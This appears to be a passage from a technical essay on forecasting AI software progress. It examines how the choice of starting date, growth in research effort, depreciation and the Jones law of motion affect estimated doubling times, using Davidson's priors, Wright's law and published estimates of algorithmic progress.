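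Davidson considered what would happen if the count began in 5000 BC. He argued that the bottom row of his table is misleading, because technology advanced much more slowly in ancient times and an ancient year should therefore count for less. Unweighted, the period from 5000 BC to 1956 is nearly 7,000 years. It was worth 168 modern years when he weighted each year by world population, 220 by economic growth, and 139 by technological progress in leading countries, for which he used French income per person. With N = 300, these weightings raised the probability of AGI by 2036 from 0.22% to around 3%.

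The same correction reduces the effect of the Greek objection on Maxwell's formula. For illustration, adding Davidson's 139 to 220 weighted years to the 124 years between 1956 and 2080 gives a doubling time of 182 to 238 years, compared with about 4,900 years if every year since 5000 BC counts equally. That is still two to three times the doubling time for a 1956 start, so weighting narrows the range but doesn't establish which starting date is right.

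A reader of the LessWrong version, *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, called the framework "useless" and doubted that a "first trial" is clearly defined, let alone that it has a sensible probability. Davidson has a good answer to part of this objection. The length of a trial is arbitrary, but he chose the first-trial probability to fit a judgement about a longer period, such as a 10% chance of success within 20 years. If a trial lasts a month instead of a year, there are more trials, each with a lower probability, and the two effects cancel. The zero point is still a matter of judgement, although the table shows that it has little influence when N is large.

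The starting date matters more when trials are defined by the amount of research instead of by calendar time. In another version of his model, Davidson defined a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years so far. At his central estimate of 11% annual growth in AI research, that is about ten trials a year, so the failure to build AGI between 1956 and 2020 counts more heavily against success. Starting in 2000 removes most of those failed trials, which raised his central estimate of the probability of AGI from 8% to 10% and his high estimate from 15% to 25%.

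Davidson also tried a start date based on what was physically possible. He supposed that the first AGI would need at least as much computing power as a human brain, and that its developers would have to run it for at least two weeks to fix its faults. On his colleague's estimate of the brain's computing power, a two-week run would take about 10²¹ operations. The count therefore excludes failures from before developers used that much compute on a single system, since success would have been impossible. This resembles starting the count with the first system that can do the task, except that it depends on hardware. This start date raised one of his compute-based estimates from about 12% to about 17%, though he said he did not literally believe the biological assumptions behind it.

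In his final central estimate, he gave 85% of the weight to a start in 1956 and 15% to a start in 2000. For his high estimate, he gave 80% to the 2000 start. He said he chose the weights by intuition.

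## What changes when research effort grows over time

Maxwell kept research effort constant in his calculation, although he noted in *Why AI may not foom* that research budgets had risen greatly in the chip industry. Exponential growth is a more realistic assumption. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites long-term exponential growth in research spending, the number of scientists and engineers, and scientific publications. If AI research grows the same way, most of it is recent, so its starting date affects the doubling time much less.

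### Adding up growing effort

Let τ be the number of years since the zero point T₀, and let I be the present research effort. If effort has grown at a constant rate g, then s years ago it was Ie^(−gs). Adding up all the effort from τ years ago until now gives

R = ∫₀^τ Ie^(−gs) ds = I(1 − e^(−gτ))/g.

Dividing by I gives the stock in years of present effort:

R/I = (1 − e^(−gτ))/g.

When gτ is small, e^(−gτ) is close to 1 − gτ, so R/I is close to τ. This is Maxwell's case, in which 80 years of research count as 80 years. When gτ is large, e^(−gτ) is close to zero and R/I approaches 1/g. If effort grows at 5% a year, the stock cannot exceed 20 years of present effort, however early the count begins. The most recent 14 calendar years contribute half of that maximum.

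In Maxwell's model, the doubling time is ln 2 × R/I. When research effort grows at a steady rate g, this approaches ln 2/g, which is also the time research effort takes to double. To use the formula, we need to know how fast research effort has been growing, but we can often ignore when it started.

### The 2080 example again

With g = 5%, effort in 2000 was only one fifty-fifth of its 2080 level. The 80 years of research amount to 19.6 years of effort at the 2080 rate, and the AI's doubling time falls from 55 years to 13.6. With g = 20%, the same 80 years amount to 5 years of effort at the 2080 rate, and the doubling time is 3.5 years. The growth rates in the table are illustrative, and parity is always in 2080.

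| Zero point (T₀) | Doubling time, g = 1% | g = 5% | g = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 34 years | 13.4 years | 3.5 years |
| 2000 | 38 years | 13.6 years | 3.5 years |
| 1956 | 49 years | 13.8 years | 3.5 years |
| 1943 | 52 years | 13.8 years | 3.5 years |
| 300 BC | 69 years | 13.9 years | 3.5 years |

At constant effort, these five dates gave doubling times from 47 to 1,650 years. At 5% growth, moving the zero point from 2000 to 1956 changes the doubling time by less than 2%, because the research done in those 44 years equals about four months of work at the 2080 rate. Even starting the count with the ancient Greeks adds only a few months to the doubling time.

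The year of parity also matters less when effort grows. With the count still starting in 2000, moving parity from 2080 to 2032 cuts the doubling time from 55 years to 22 if effort is constant, but only from 13.6 years to 11.1 if effort grows at 5%.

The AI's advantage over human researchers almost disappears too. With constant effort, the AI doubled the stock in 69% of the time people would have needed. If the human community grows at 5% a year, it doubles the stock in 13.7 years, less than a month later than the AI working alone. In this model, the AI's improvements to itself have about the same effect as hiring 5% more researchers every year.

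### When the date still matters

The elasticity of the stock with respect to τ is the percentage change in R/I for a 1% change in the length of the count. Differentiating the formula gives e^(−gτ), and multiplying by τ and dividing by R/I gives

elasticity = gτ/(e^(gτ) − 1).

The elasticity is 1 when effort doesn't grow, so a 10% longer count gives a 10% longer doubling time. It falls towards zero as gτ rises. If effort has grown M-fold since T₀, then M = e^(gτ) and the elasticity is (ln M)/(M − 1).

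| Growth in effort since T₀ | Elasticity | Effect of a 10% longer count on the doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10% |
| 2-fold | 0.69 | about 7% |
| 10-fold | 0.26 | about 2.6% |
| 55-fold (2000 to 2080 at 5%) | 0.07 | about 0.7% |
| 1,000-fold | 0.007 | about 0.07% |

The elasticity describes small changes in τ and overstates the effect of a large extension, because it keeps falling as the count gets longer.

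The starting date matters if effort has grown little since T₀, for example because growth is slow. In the 1% column of the earlier table, starting in 1956 instead of 2012 adds 15 years to the doubling time. Effort in computing has probably grown faster than 1% a year. Forethought puts the growth at around 7% a year, using American data for 1970 to 2014 as a rough proxy for software research. Over that period, programming jobs rose about 12-fold and bachelor's degrees in computer science about 25-fold. At 7% a year, starting the count in 1956 instead of 1970 would have raised the stock in 2014 by only 3%.

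Growth in research effort can also make little difference because T₀ is recent. If the count starts in 2075, the illustrative date of the first useful system, the doubling time is 3.1 years at 5% growth and 3.5 years at constant effort. The two are close because the count includes only five years of growth. The forecast is still either 3 years or 14, depending on the choice of T₀.

An early parity date has a similar effect. If parity comes in 2032 and effort grows at 5%, the doubling time is 8.8 years counting from 2012 and 13.6 years counting from 1956. At 20% growth, the doubling times are 3.4 and 3.5 years.

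### A break in the trend

The formula assumes a single growth rate. Suppose instead, for illustration, that effort grew at 5% a year for a very long time and then at 40% a year for the last four years.

Research since the break equals (1 − e^(−1.6))/0.4 = 2.0 years of effort at the present rate. Research before the break equaled 20 years of effort at the rate then, but effort has since grown almost fivefold, so that research now equals only 20 × e^(−1.6) = 4.0 years. The total is therefore 6.0 years of present effort, two-thirds of which came before the break.

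Counting research only from the break gives a stock of 2.0 years and a doubling time of 1.4 years, whereas the full count gives a doubling time of 4.2 years. A forecaster who observes 40% growth and applies the shortcut 1/g makes a less obvious mistake, getting a stock of 2.5 years and a doubling time of 1.7 years without choosing a starting date. The shortcut works only after the new growth rate has lasted long enough for the earlier research to become negligible.

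| Years since the break | R/I, full count | R/I, counting from the break | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.2 years | 0.8 years | 17 |
| 2 | 10.4 years | 1.4 years | 7.5 |
| 4 | 6.0 years | 2.0 years | 3.0 |
| 8 | 3.2 years | 2.4 years | 1.3 |
| 12 | 2.6 years | 2.5 years | 1.1 |

Including the slow period in cumulative research changes the doubling time, but the choice of starting date within that period hardly matters, for the same reason as before.

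### How fast has AI research staff grown?

The best data cover employees of a few leading companies. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* (Heninger, 2025) combines company statements, news reports and estimates from market research firms. It also gives growth rates based on Epoch AI's staff counts, which leave out the market research estimates.

| Company | Staff counts | Growth per year | g | 1/g |
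|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Heninger | 2.0-fold | 0.69 | 1.4 years |
| OpenAI | Epoch AI | 1.7-fold | 0.53 | 1.9 years |
| Anthropic | Heninger | 2.4-fold | 0.88 | 1.1 years |
| Anthropic | Epoch AI | 3-fold | 1.10 | 0.9 years |
| Google DeepMind | Heninger | 1.4-fold | 0.34 | 3.0 years |

Other estimates are similar. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, assembled data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Cunningham and colleagues report that, in those data, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic grew two- to threefold a year between 2022 and 2024. The estimates are not fully independent, since half of Heninger's DeepMind figures come from Whitfill and Wu.

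The numbers are also imprecise. Some of Heninger's sources give only a year or a month, and he found that his choice of exact dates could change a growth rate by 0.4-fold a year. Epoch AI warns that individual figures in *AI companies*, the database behind the alternative counts, are not completely reliable and that companies differ in which work they outsource. Many OpenAI employees are in support roles, while people doing the same jobs for Google may not appear in DeepMind's total. Hiring a large sales team therefore looks like an increase in research effort.

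OpenAI's headcount probably began growing faster around 2022, when it released ChatGPT. Heninger's 2.0-fold figure can't show whether this happened, because he fitted a single rate to OpenAI data going back to 2015. But The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI grew from 375 employees in February 2023 to 770 later that year, while Anthropic grew from 85 to 300. Heninger's figure for OpenAI in about September 2025 is 7,400, which implies 3.2-fold growth a year since February 2023. This comparison mixes two kinds of source, and the market research firms' counts for OpenAI have been about twice as high as media reports since the end of 2023. Halving the 7,400 to adjust for this still gives 2.4-fold growth a year.

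That is weak evidence of a break in the whole field. A company can grow by hiring people who already did AI research elsewhere, which adds little to the world's total. Forethought estimates that perhaps hundreds of thousands of people do some form of AI software research, but the vast majority don't work on the most advanced systems. Davidson's central estimate of the whole field's growth, made in 2021, was 11% a year. Nobody in this debate has tracked the whole field through 2022 with a single method.

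To illustrate how much a break in the growth rate would matter, suppose that effort grew at 11% a year until the end of 2022 and has since grown for four years at the pace of one of these companies. At OpenAI's 2.0-fold a year, the full stock of research equals 1.9 years of work at the present level of effort, and 30% of it predates 2023. At DeepMind's 1.4-fold a year, the stock equals 4.6 years, and the share from before 2023 rises to 52% because recent growth is slower. Starting the count in 2023 would cut the doubling time by the same percentages.

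Other research inputs are growing faster than staff. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that compute spending grows fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, though this includes the cost of serving customers. The value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use has recently doubled about every month. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model, and another that the total stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year. As an illustration, if staff, weighted one-third, doubles every year and compute, weighted two-thirds, grows as fast as the chip stock, total effort grows about 2.8-fold a year. The shortcut 1/g then gives a stock equal to only one year of research at the current rate, but it is probably wrong because this growth is so recent.

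None of these rates can last until 2080. Heninger's trend would give OpenAI 32 billion employees by 2047, a result he calls ridiculous. When growth slows, the stock in years of present effort rises again. Its change per year is

d(R/I)/dt = 1 − g × R/I.

If effort stops growing, R/I rises by one year every year, as in Maxwell's original example. In the trend-break illustration, ten years of constant effort after the boom would raise the full stock from 6 to 16 years and the doubling time from 4.2 to 11.1 years. A forecast for 2080 therefore depends on how long the current boom lasts and how effort changes afterward.

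### Starting a stock without a starting date

Economists face the same problem when they measure the research stock of a firm or a country, because research began long before the records did. Their usual solution is the perpetual inventory method. Each year, they take the previous stock, subtract a fraction δ for depreciation and add the year's new research. To get the stock at the start of the data, they assume that effort had already been growing at a constant rate g for a very long time. Research from s years earlier was then smaller by a factor of e^(−gs), and depreciation has reduced it by a further e^(−δs). Adding up all the earlier years gives

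initial stock = I₀/(g + δ),

where I₀ is the effort in the first year of data.

The depreciation rate δ for business research is commonly set at 15% a year. If the first year's effort is 100 units and g is 5%, the initial stock is 100/0.20 = 500 units. Without depreciation, it would be 2,000. This method doesn't require a date when research began, but it replaces T₀ with an assumption about earlier growth, which may also be wrong.

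An error in the initial stock becomes a smaller share of the total as new research accumulates. If effort continues to grow at g, that share is multiplied by e^(−(g+δ)t) after t years. In the example, 14% of the original percentage error remains after ten years, compared with 61% without depreciation. Economists can reduce this error by starting the series well before the period they want to study.

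Economists often estimate g from the first few years of the series. AI researchers can't easily do the same if their data begin with the boom. Suppose the series starts when staff numbers begin to double every year, but earlier growth was 11%. With no depreciation, the method gives an initial stock of 1.4 years of effort, when the true figure is 9.1. With 15% depreciation, it gives 1.2 years instead of 3.8. The error can also bias estimates of the returns to research.

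### What obsolescence does to the answer

Depreciation changes the growing-effort formula in a simple way, by replacing g with g + δ:

R/I = (1 − e^(−(g+δ)τ))/(g + δ).

The starting date matters even less if research loses value over time. At a depreciation rate (δ) of 15% a year, research from 20 years ago keeps only 5% of its value, so the research stock is almost the same whether the count begins in 2000 or 1956, even if effort is constant.

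With g at 5% and δ at 15%, this smaller stock equals 5 years of research at the current rate, so new research adds 20% to it each year. The stock also loses 15% of its value each year, which leaves a net growth rate of 5% and a doubling time of 13.9 years. Putting the stock straight into ln 2 × R/I omits this loss and gives a doubling time of only 3.5 years. The table corrects for the loss in the example with a 2000 start and parity in 2080.

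| g | δ | R/I | Added per year | Lost per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 80 years | 1.25% | 0 | 55 years |
| 0 | 15% | 6.7 years | 15% | 15% | never, in practice |
| 5% | 0 | 19.6 years | 5.1% | 0 | 13.6 years |
| 5% | 15% | 5.0 years | 20% | 15% | 13.9 years |

In the second row, researchers spend all their effort replacing what has become obsolete. That makes little sense for the software level A, though it can be true of a firm's research, which loses commercial value as competitors copy it. If all AI research stopped tomorrow, existing programs would need no more computing power next year than they do now, so A would not fall by 15%.

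When AI researchers abandon one approach for another, the old work drops out of the research stock all at once, but software built with the new approach is unaffected. This is equivalent to moving T₀ to the start of the new approach. In the trend-break example, if the boom began with a new approach that did not build on earlier work, the correct doubling time would be 1.4 years rather than 4.2.

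## Diminishing returns: the starting point as a constant of integration

In Maxwell's calculation, every year of research adds the same amount to the quality of AI software. Economists who study innovation use a more general equation, in which improvements can become harder or easier to find as a technology advances. Charles Jones introduced it in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995) to describe the productivity of whole economies, and researchers have since applied it to computer hardware, farming and medicine. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call it the Jones law of motion:

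(1/A)(dA/dt) = θA^(−β)I^λ.

The left side is the growth rate of software. On the right, I is research effort and θ is a constant that sets the overall speed.

The exponent β describes how past progress affects further progress. If β = 1, each doubling of the software level halves the growth rate that a given effort produces. If β = 0, the same effort always produces the same growth rate, and if β is negative, earlier discoveries make later ones easier. At constant effort, the law becomes dA/dt = kA^m, the equation from the first section, with m = 1 − β. Cunningham and colleagues report that m is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, so β is clearly positive there.

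The exponent λ determines how much faster progress gets when more people work at once. If λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ = 0.5, they make progress only 41% faster, because they duplicate some work or wait for each other's results, which economists call "stepping on toes". With λ = 0.5, ten researchers working for ten years achieve about three times as much as 100 researchers working for one year, although both groups put in 100 researcher-years. A meta-analysis cited by Erdil and colleagues found fairly strong diminishing returns of this kind.

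### Integrating the law

To find the level of software after a period of research, we first multiply both sides of the law by A^β:

A^(β−1) dA/dt = θI^λ.

By the chain rule, the left side is the rate of change of A^β, divided by β:

(1/β) d(A^β)/dt = θI^λ.

We then integrate from the date when the data begin, when software is at level A₀, up to the present. Multiplying by β gives

A^β = A₀^β + βθ∫I^λ dt.

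The integral includes only research done since the data began. The constant of integration, A₀^β, accounts for all earlier research and replaces the zero point.

Suppose β, λ and θ all equal 1, effort is one unit a year, and software started from nothing in 1956. Software then reaches level 44 in 2000 and level 124 in 2080. Someone whose data begin in 2000 can get the same answer for 2080 by adding 80 years of research to a starting level of 44, without knowing anything about 1956. Maxwell's version sets the starting level to zero, which gives 80 instead of 124.

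This is a partial answer to the objection about the ancient Greeks. We don't have to decide how many modern research years Greek logic was worth, because its contribution is already part of A₀. When λ = 1, we can convert the starting level into an amount of research:

R₀ = A₀^β/(βθ).

This is the research that would have raised software from zero to A₀ if the law had always held. It need not match the hours anyone actually worked. To calculate it, we need β and θ instead of a date, and researchers can try to estimate both parameters from data.

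A finite R₀ exists only if β is positive. If β = 0 and λ = 1, the integral is ln A = ln A₀ + θ∫I dt, so software is exponential in cumulative research. This is the case where the zero point doesn't matter. If β is negative, no finite amount of past research could have brought software up from zero.

### A power law

With λ = 1 and β positive, let R be R₀ plus all research since the data began. The integrated law becomes A^β = βθR, and therefore

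A = (βθR)^(1/β).

The returns to research are r = λ/β, which here equals 1/β, so A is proportional to R^r. Doubling cumulative research multiplies software by 2^r, which is r doublings.

If λ is below 1, the relevant stock is the sum of I^λ, and early research counts for more because fewer people were doing it. In the earlier example where effort grows at 5% a year until 2080, moving the start of the count from 2000 to 1956 increases the stock by about 10% if λ = 0.5, but by less than 2% if λ = 1.

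We could also start the data early enough that the starting level hardly matters. The constant A₀^β disappears if the law holds back to a time when A was zero, but Erdil and colleagues think few fields have obeyed the same law for that long. They recommend choosing a start date when A^β was much smaller than it is today, though they warn that it's hard to tell which dates qualify without knowing β.

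In the GPT-2 case, where the data begin in 2019 and the gain is 700-fold, the share of cumulative research done before then depends heavily on β. This share is A₀^β divided by today's A^β, or 700^(−β). It is 0.14% if β = 1, 3.8% if β = 0.5, and 52% if β = 0.1, where ideas get harder to find only slowly.

### The time to the next doubling

For software to double, cumulative research must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). The extra research needed is R(2^(1/r) − 1), and a community working at a constant effort of I per year completes it in

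time to next doubling = (R/I)(2^(1/r) − 1).

The table applies this formula to Maxwell's stock of 80 years and to a stock of 5 years, roughly what would accumulate over the same period if effort grew at 20% a year. The values of r are illustrative.

| Returns to research (r) | Extra research needed | Next doubling, R/I = 80 | Next doubling, R/I = 5 | Each later doubling takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
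| 0.5 | 300% | 240 years | 15 years | 4 times as long as the last |
| 1 | 100% | 80 years | 5 years | 2 times as long |
| 2 | 41% | 33 years | 2.1 years | 1.4 times as long |

Maxwell's example is the case r = 1, with β and λ both equal to 1. The law then reduces to dA/dt = θI, so software grows linearly with cumulative research. The 80 years in the table are for human researchers working at constant effort, while his self-improving AI took 55 years.

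The last column also gives the factor in Maxwell's tiers test, because each tier takes 2^(1/r) times the labour of the one before. In the earlier table of tiers, a factor of 1.5 corresponds to r = 1.7, a factor of 2 to r = 1, and a factor of 3 to r = 0.63.

At constant effort, each doubling takes longer than the last for every positive r, so extrapolating from today's growth rate underestimates the time to the next one. Software currently grows at a rate of r × I/R. With r = 0.5 and R/I = 80 years, that rate corresponds to a doubling time of 111 years, but the next doubling takes 240 years.

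The starting date affects the doubling time for every value of r, because the doubling time is proportional to R/I. At constant effort, starting the count in 1956 instead of 2000 makes the next doubling 55% longer in every row. But r can matter more than the date. Counting from 1956 with r = 2 gives a doubling time of 51 years, compared with 80 years when counting from 2000 with r = 1.

### When the law is appropriate

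Erdil and colleagues consider the law appropriate if we expect exponential growth in research effort to lead eventually to exponential growth in A. Under it, the growth rate of A is constant only if A^β grows as fast as I^λ, so if effort grows at rate g, software must grow at λg/β, or rg. Economists call this state balanced growth. With positive β and λ, software approaches it from any starting level.

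The same criterion helps in choosing a scale for A. Elo ratings measure the playing strength of chess programs on an interval scale, based on game results. For the chess program Stockfish, Erdil and colleagues convert a rating gain of E points into an efficiency gain of e^(E/143), so gaining about 99 points is equivalent to doubling computing power. If exponentially growing effort adds a steady number of points each year, this efficiency measure grows exponentially, so it is a suitable A and the rating itself is not.

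An exponential relationship between software and cumulative research would make the zero point irrelevant, but the criterion also rules it out, at least while effort is growing. If R grows exponentially and A is exponential in R, the growth rate of A rises exponentially instead of staying steady. Jones rejected many earlier growth models for a similar reason. In those models, more research effort leads to faster growth, and he argued that the record of industrialised economies contradicts this. His evidence concerned whole economies, though, and AI software may behave differently.

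The law can also fail because it omits a source of progress, such as better hardware. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* notes that hardware and software have historically improved at similarly rapid rates, perhaps because better hardware lets researchers try more complex algorithms. If *I* includes only researchers, the equation attributes to them gains that came partly from faster computers.

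### Why steady growth hides the cause

Under balanced growth, a power law in research is also an exponential in time. If R is proportional to e^(gt), then R^r is proportional to e^(rgt). A chart of software progress over time would therefore look the same if progress depended only on time.

Researchers have studied this problem in manufacturing. In 1936, the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright observed that the cost of making an aeroplane falls as a power of the number already built. This relationship, now called Wright's law, also appears in other industries. *From Sputnik to Starship* found that a 1% rise in the cumulative payload sent into space was associated with a 0.34% fall in the launch cost per kilogram, or about a fifth for each doubling of cumulative payload. The rival hypothesis is a generalised Moore's law, in which costs fall exponentially with time regardless of how much is produced.

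Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested both laws on 62 technologies, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. They repeatedly fitted each law to the early part of a technology's data and used it to forecast the rest. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law did almost as well.

Sahal had explained this in 1979. If cumulative production grows exponentially at rate g and cost falls exponentially at rate μ, eliminating time from the two equations gives Wright's law with an exponent of μ/g. In Nagy and colleagues' data, cumulative production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case, and the fitted exponents were close to Sahal's prediction. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues repeated the comparison for 51 technologies, including the four below, in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017).

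| Technology | Yearly fall in log cost (μ) | Yearly rise in log cumulative production (g) | μ/g | Exponent fitted directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | 0.121 | 0.318 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Transistors | 0.498 | 0.582 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Computer memory (DRAM) | 0.446 | 0.634 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Wind turbines | 0.038 | 0.357 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

The match is worst for wind turbines, whose growth in cumulative production was very uneven. Uneven growth helps separate the two laws, but adding up production removes most of the unevenness. Lafond and colleagues derive an approximation in which, if production grows at 5% a year, only about a sixth of its volatility remains in the cumulative total.

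They also had to estimate production from before the data begin, using the perpetual inventory method without depreciation. Milk production grew at only 0.8% a year, so its estimated initial stock was 1/0.008, or roughly 125, years of output. With such a large initial stock, cumulative production grows slowly, and the fitted exponent for milk is 2.6, one of the highest in the dataset. An assumption about unobserved production can therefore greatly affect the apparent returns to experience.

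For AI, steady growth also makes it hard to distinguish β from λ. If software and effort both grow exponentially, we can estimate only the ratio r from the data. Erdil and colleagues examined a dataset on American productivity in which the two series had a correlation of 0.974. Its 67 yearly observations were worth only about three independent ones for estimating β and λ separately.

This affects forecasts once the trend in effort changes. Suppose effort and software have both grown at 5% a year for a very long time, so r = 1, and effort then stops growing. Every row of this illustrative table fits the past equally well.

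| λ and β | Next doubling at constant effort |
|---|---|
| Both 1 | 20 years |
| Both 0.5 | 16.6 years |
| Both 0 (progress depends only on time) | 13.9 years |

To find out which row is right, we need a period when effort departed from exponential growth. Nagy and colleagues said their database had too few such cases. The Second World War provided many, because American arms production rose steeply and later fell. Military orders also depended mainly on needs at the front, so there is less risk of mistaking the effect of low prices on demand for an effect of experience on cost. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, assembled data on hundreds of American military products. Monthly output of one Ford armoured car peaked in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, yet the labour needed per vehicle kept falling. Across all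 the products, they attributed about half of the fall in costs to experience and half to a time trend.

Weapons manufacturing is only loosely comparable to AI research, and the share of progress that came from outside causes varied greatly between products. But if half of AI software progress also came from outside causes that advance steadily with time, dividing the growth rate of software by the growth rate of research would give twice the true r.

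## Inferring the starting point from measured progress

The constant R₀ replaces a starting date with an amount of research, but calculating it requires θ, which nobody can observe directly. We don't need θ if we know how fast software is improving now. For a given β, rapid progress means that current research is increasing the stock by a large fraction, so the stock must be small compared with a year's work.

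### From speed to stock

Let g_A be the growth rate of software. The Jones law is then g_A = θA^(−β)I^λ, which rearranges to θI^λ = g_A × A^β. According to the integrated law, the total research stock, including research from before the data begin, is A^β/(βθ). Dividing by I^λ, the amount that a year of present effort adds, gives

effective stock = A^β/(βθI^λ) = 1/(β × g_A).

The answer is in years of present effort. It contains no date, and both θ and the units of A have cancelled. When λ = 1, 1/β equals r, so

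R/I = r/g_A.

Suppose software efficiency triples every year, so that g_A = ln 3 = 1.10. With r = 1.2, a published estimate that the next section examines, the effective stock is 1.2/1.10, or about 1.1 years, compared with Maxwell's 80. With the same r, a stock of 80 years would mean software improves by only 1.5% a year.

The growing-effort formula gives the same stock if effort has grown 2.5-fold a year for a decade, so this result doesn't mean that AI research began 13 months ago. The two methods roughly agree, because that growth rate is within the range for staff at leading AI companies.

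We can also use measured progress to test Maxwell's straight line. Cunningham and colleagues state in a footnote, without explaining how they obtained the figure, that GPT-2's training time fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. If effort was constant and software was proportional to cumulative research, the research stock in 2019 was x years, where (x + 7)/x = 700, which gives x = 3.7 days. All AI research before GPT-2 would then have been worth less than a week of work, which is absurd. With a zero point in 2000, the same assumptions imply a gain of only 37% over those seven years.

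The result is more sensible if effort grows. For example, if effort grows 2.5-fold a year from 2019 and r is 1.2, cumulative research has to rise 235-fold to produce a 700-fold gain in software. The seven years to 2026 add 665 years of work at the 2019 level, so cumulative research in 2019 must have equaled 2.8 years of work at that level. The total in 2026 equals 1.1 years of work at the much higher 2026 level.

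### How fast software has improved

Epoch AI's newsletter post collects published estimates of the speed of software progress. Some researchers choose a level of performance and measure how quickly the compute used by models that reach it falls over time. Others fit a statistical model that relates performance to compute and release date, then derive the rate from its parameters.

Anson Ho, who wrote the post, is the first author of two of the studies. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) considered only the first stage of training and found a threefold rate. Many later analyses use that rate, including the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and found rates between sixfold and twentyfold, depending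 on the method. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) also found a threefold rate.

Aaron Scher (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimated catch-up progress, which is the yearly fall in the compute needed to match an existing model. His median result was 16-fold a year, and his overall judgement was 20-fold. The table shows the effective stock that each estimate implies if r is 1.2.

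| Estimate | Gain per year | Range | Effective stock (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 case | 2.5-fold | none given | 1.3 years |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 | 1.1 years (0.3 to 3.0) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3-fold | 2 to 40 | 1.1 years (0.3 to 1.7) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), main method | 6-fold | 2 to 50 | 0.7 years (0.3 to 1.7) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), direct observation | 10-fold | 2 to 400 | 0.5 years (0.2 to 1.7) |
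| Ho and colleagues (2025), simple regression | 20-fold | 7 to 40 | 0.4 years (0.3 to 0.6) |
| Scher, overall judgement | 20-fold | 2 to 200 | 0.4 years (0.2 to 1.7) |

The ranges are wide partly because companies often don't disclose how much compute they used, which leaves only a few models to compare at each level of performance. With so few, comparing a single pair can give an implausible rate. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after the similarly capable Grok 4 and used about a fifth of the training compute. If that pace continued for a year, the gain would be 5¹², or about 244 million-fold.

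Statistical models have a different weakness. In one of his papers, Ho assumed that software improves exponentially and that every company has equally good software at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that this could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high. A correction that large would reduce software growth from threefold to 13% a year and raise the effective stock to almost ten years. This is by far the largest correction in the debate, but the stock would still be much smaller than 80 years.

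Catch-up estimates may also exaggerate what research achieves at the frontier. Developers can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute. Developers can save compute this way when they copy an existing capability, but not when they are trying to build the most capable model, because they have no better model to copy.

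Other omissions make the estimates too low. Most estimates capture little of the progress in post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant or a system that reasons before answering. Epoch AI's post cites a roughly tenfold efficiency gain from early reasoning models on some science and mathematics tests.

Deciding how much of the gain to credit to research is also difficult. The experiments that found larger gains at larger scales imply progress of 2.23-fold a year for models trained with 10²³ operations. Most of that progress came from two changes, the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data. The 2.23-fold figure is tentative because the researchers extrapolated across five orders of magnitude to get it. But if, say, half of the measured growth rate g_A came from bigger training runs rather than research, the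 effective stock at r = 1.2 would double.

All the stocks in the table depend on a fixed r. Cunningham and colleagues instead calculate r by dividing the growth rate of software by the growth rate of effort. They assume both triple every year, which gives r = 1. Substituting r = g_A/g into r/g_A gives 1/g, the shortcut for steadily growing effort. A higher estimate of software growth therefore raises r but leaves the stock unchanged. Measuring software progress improves our estimate of the stock only if we have separate evidence about r.

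### The starting level in GATE

*GATE* (2025) is an economic model from Epoch AI that simulates how investment in AI leads to automation and economic growth. It includes the Jones law for software, with yearly spending on software research as the measure of effort. The simulation starts in 2025 with the software level set to 1.

Setting the 2025 software level to 1 only fixes the unit, so a later level of 2 means twice the efficiency of 2025. If the modellers had set it to 100 instead, they would have needed a larger θ to get the same growth, but the effective stock would have been the same.

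The assumptions that determine the stock are the initial growth rate, 70% a year, and the exponent β, which is 0.32 (GATE calls it φ). They give

effective stock = 1/(0.32 × 0.70) ≈ 4.5 years.

The modellers use 0.70 as a continuous rate, so software initially doubles in almost exactly a year. This agrees with the older studies they cite, which found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 9 to 16 months. If 0.70 instead meant a 70% gain over a year, g_A would be 0.53 and the stock would be 5.9 years.

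The value of λ is harder to determine because GATE gives three numbers. The paper starts from 0.4, an estimate for human researchers based on the chess program Stockfish, and multiplies it by 0.35 to convert from growth in spending to growth in labour, which gives 0.14. However, its table of software parameters lists a default of 0.0625 and a range of 0.14 to 1. The default can't be below the minimum, and the hardware table has the same two numbers the other way round, so this is probably a printing error. The paper's value for θ, 0.0307, confirms this, because it equals 0.70 × (5 billion)^(−λ) when λ is 0.14. With λ = 0.0625, θ would be 0.17.

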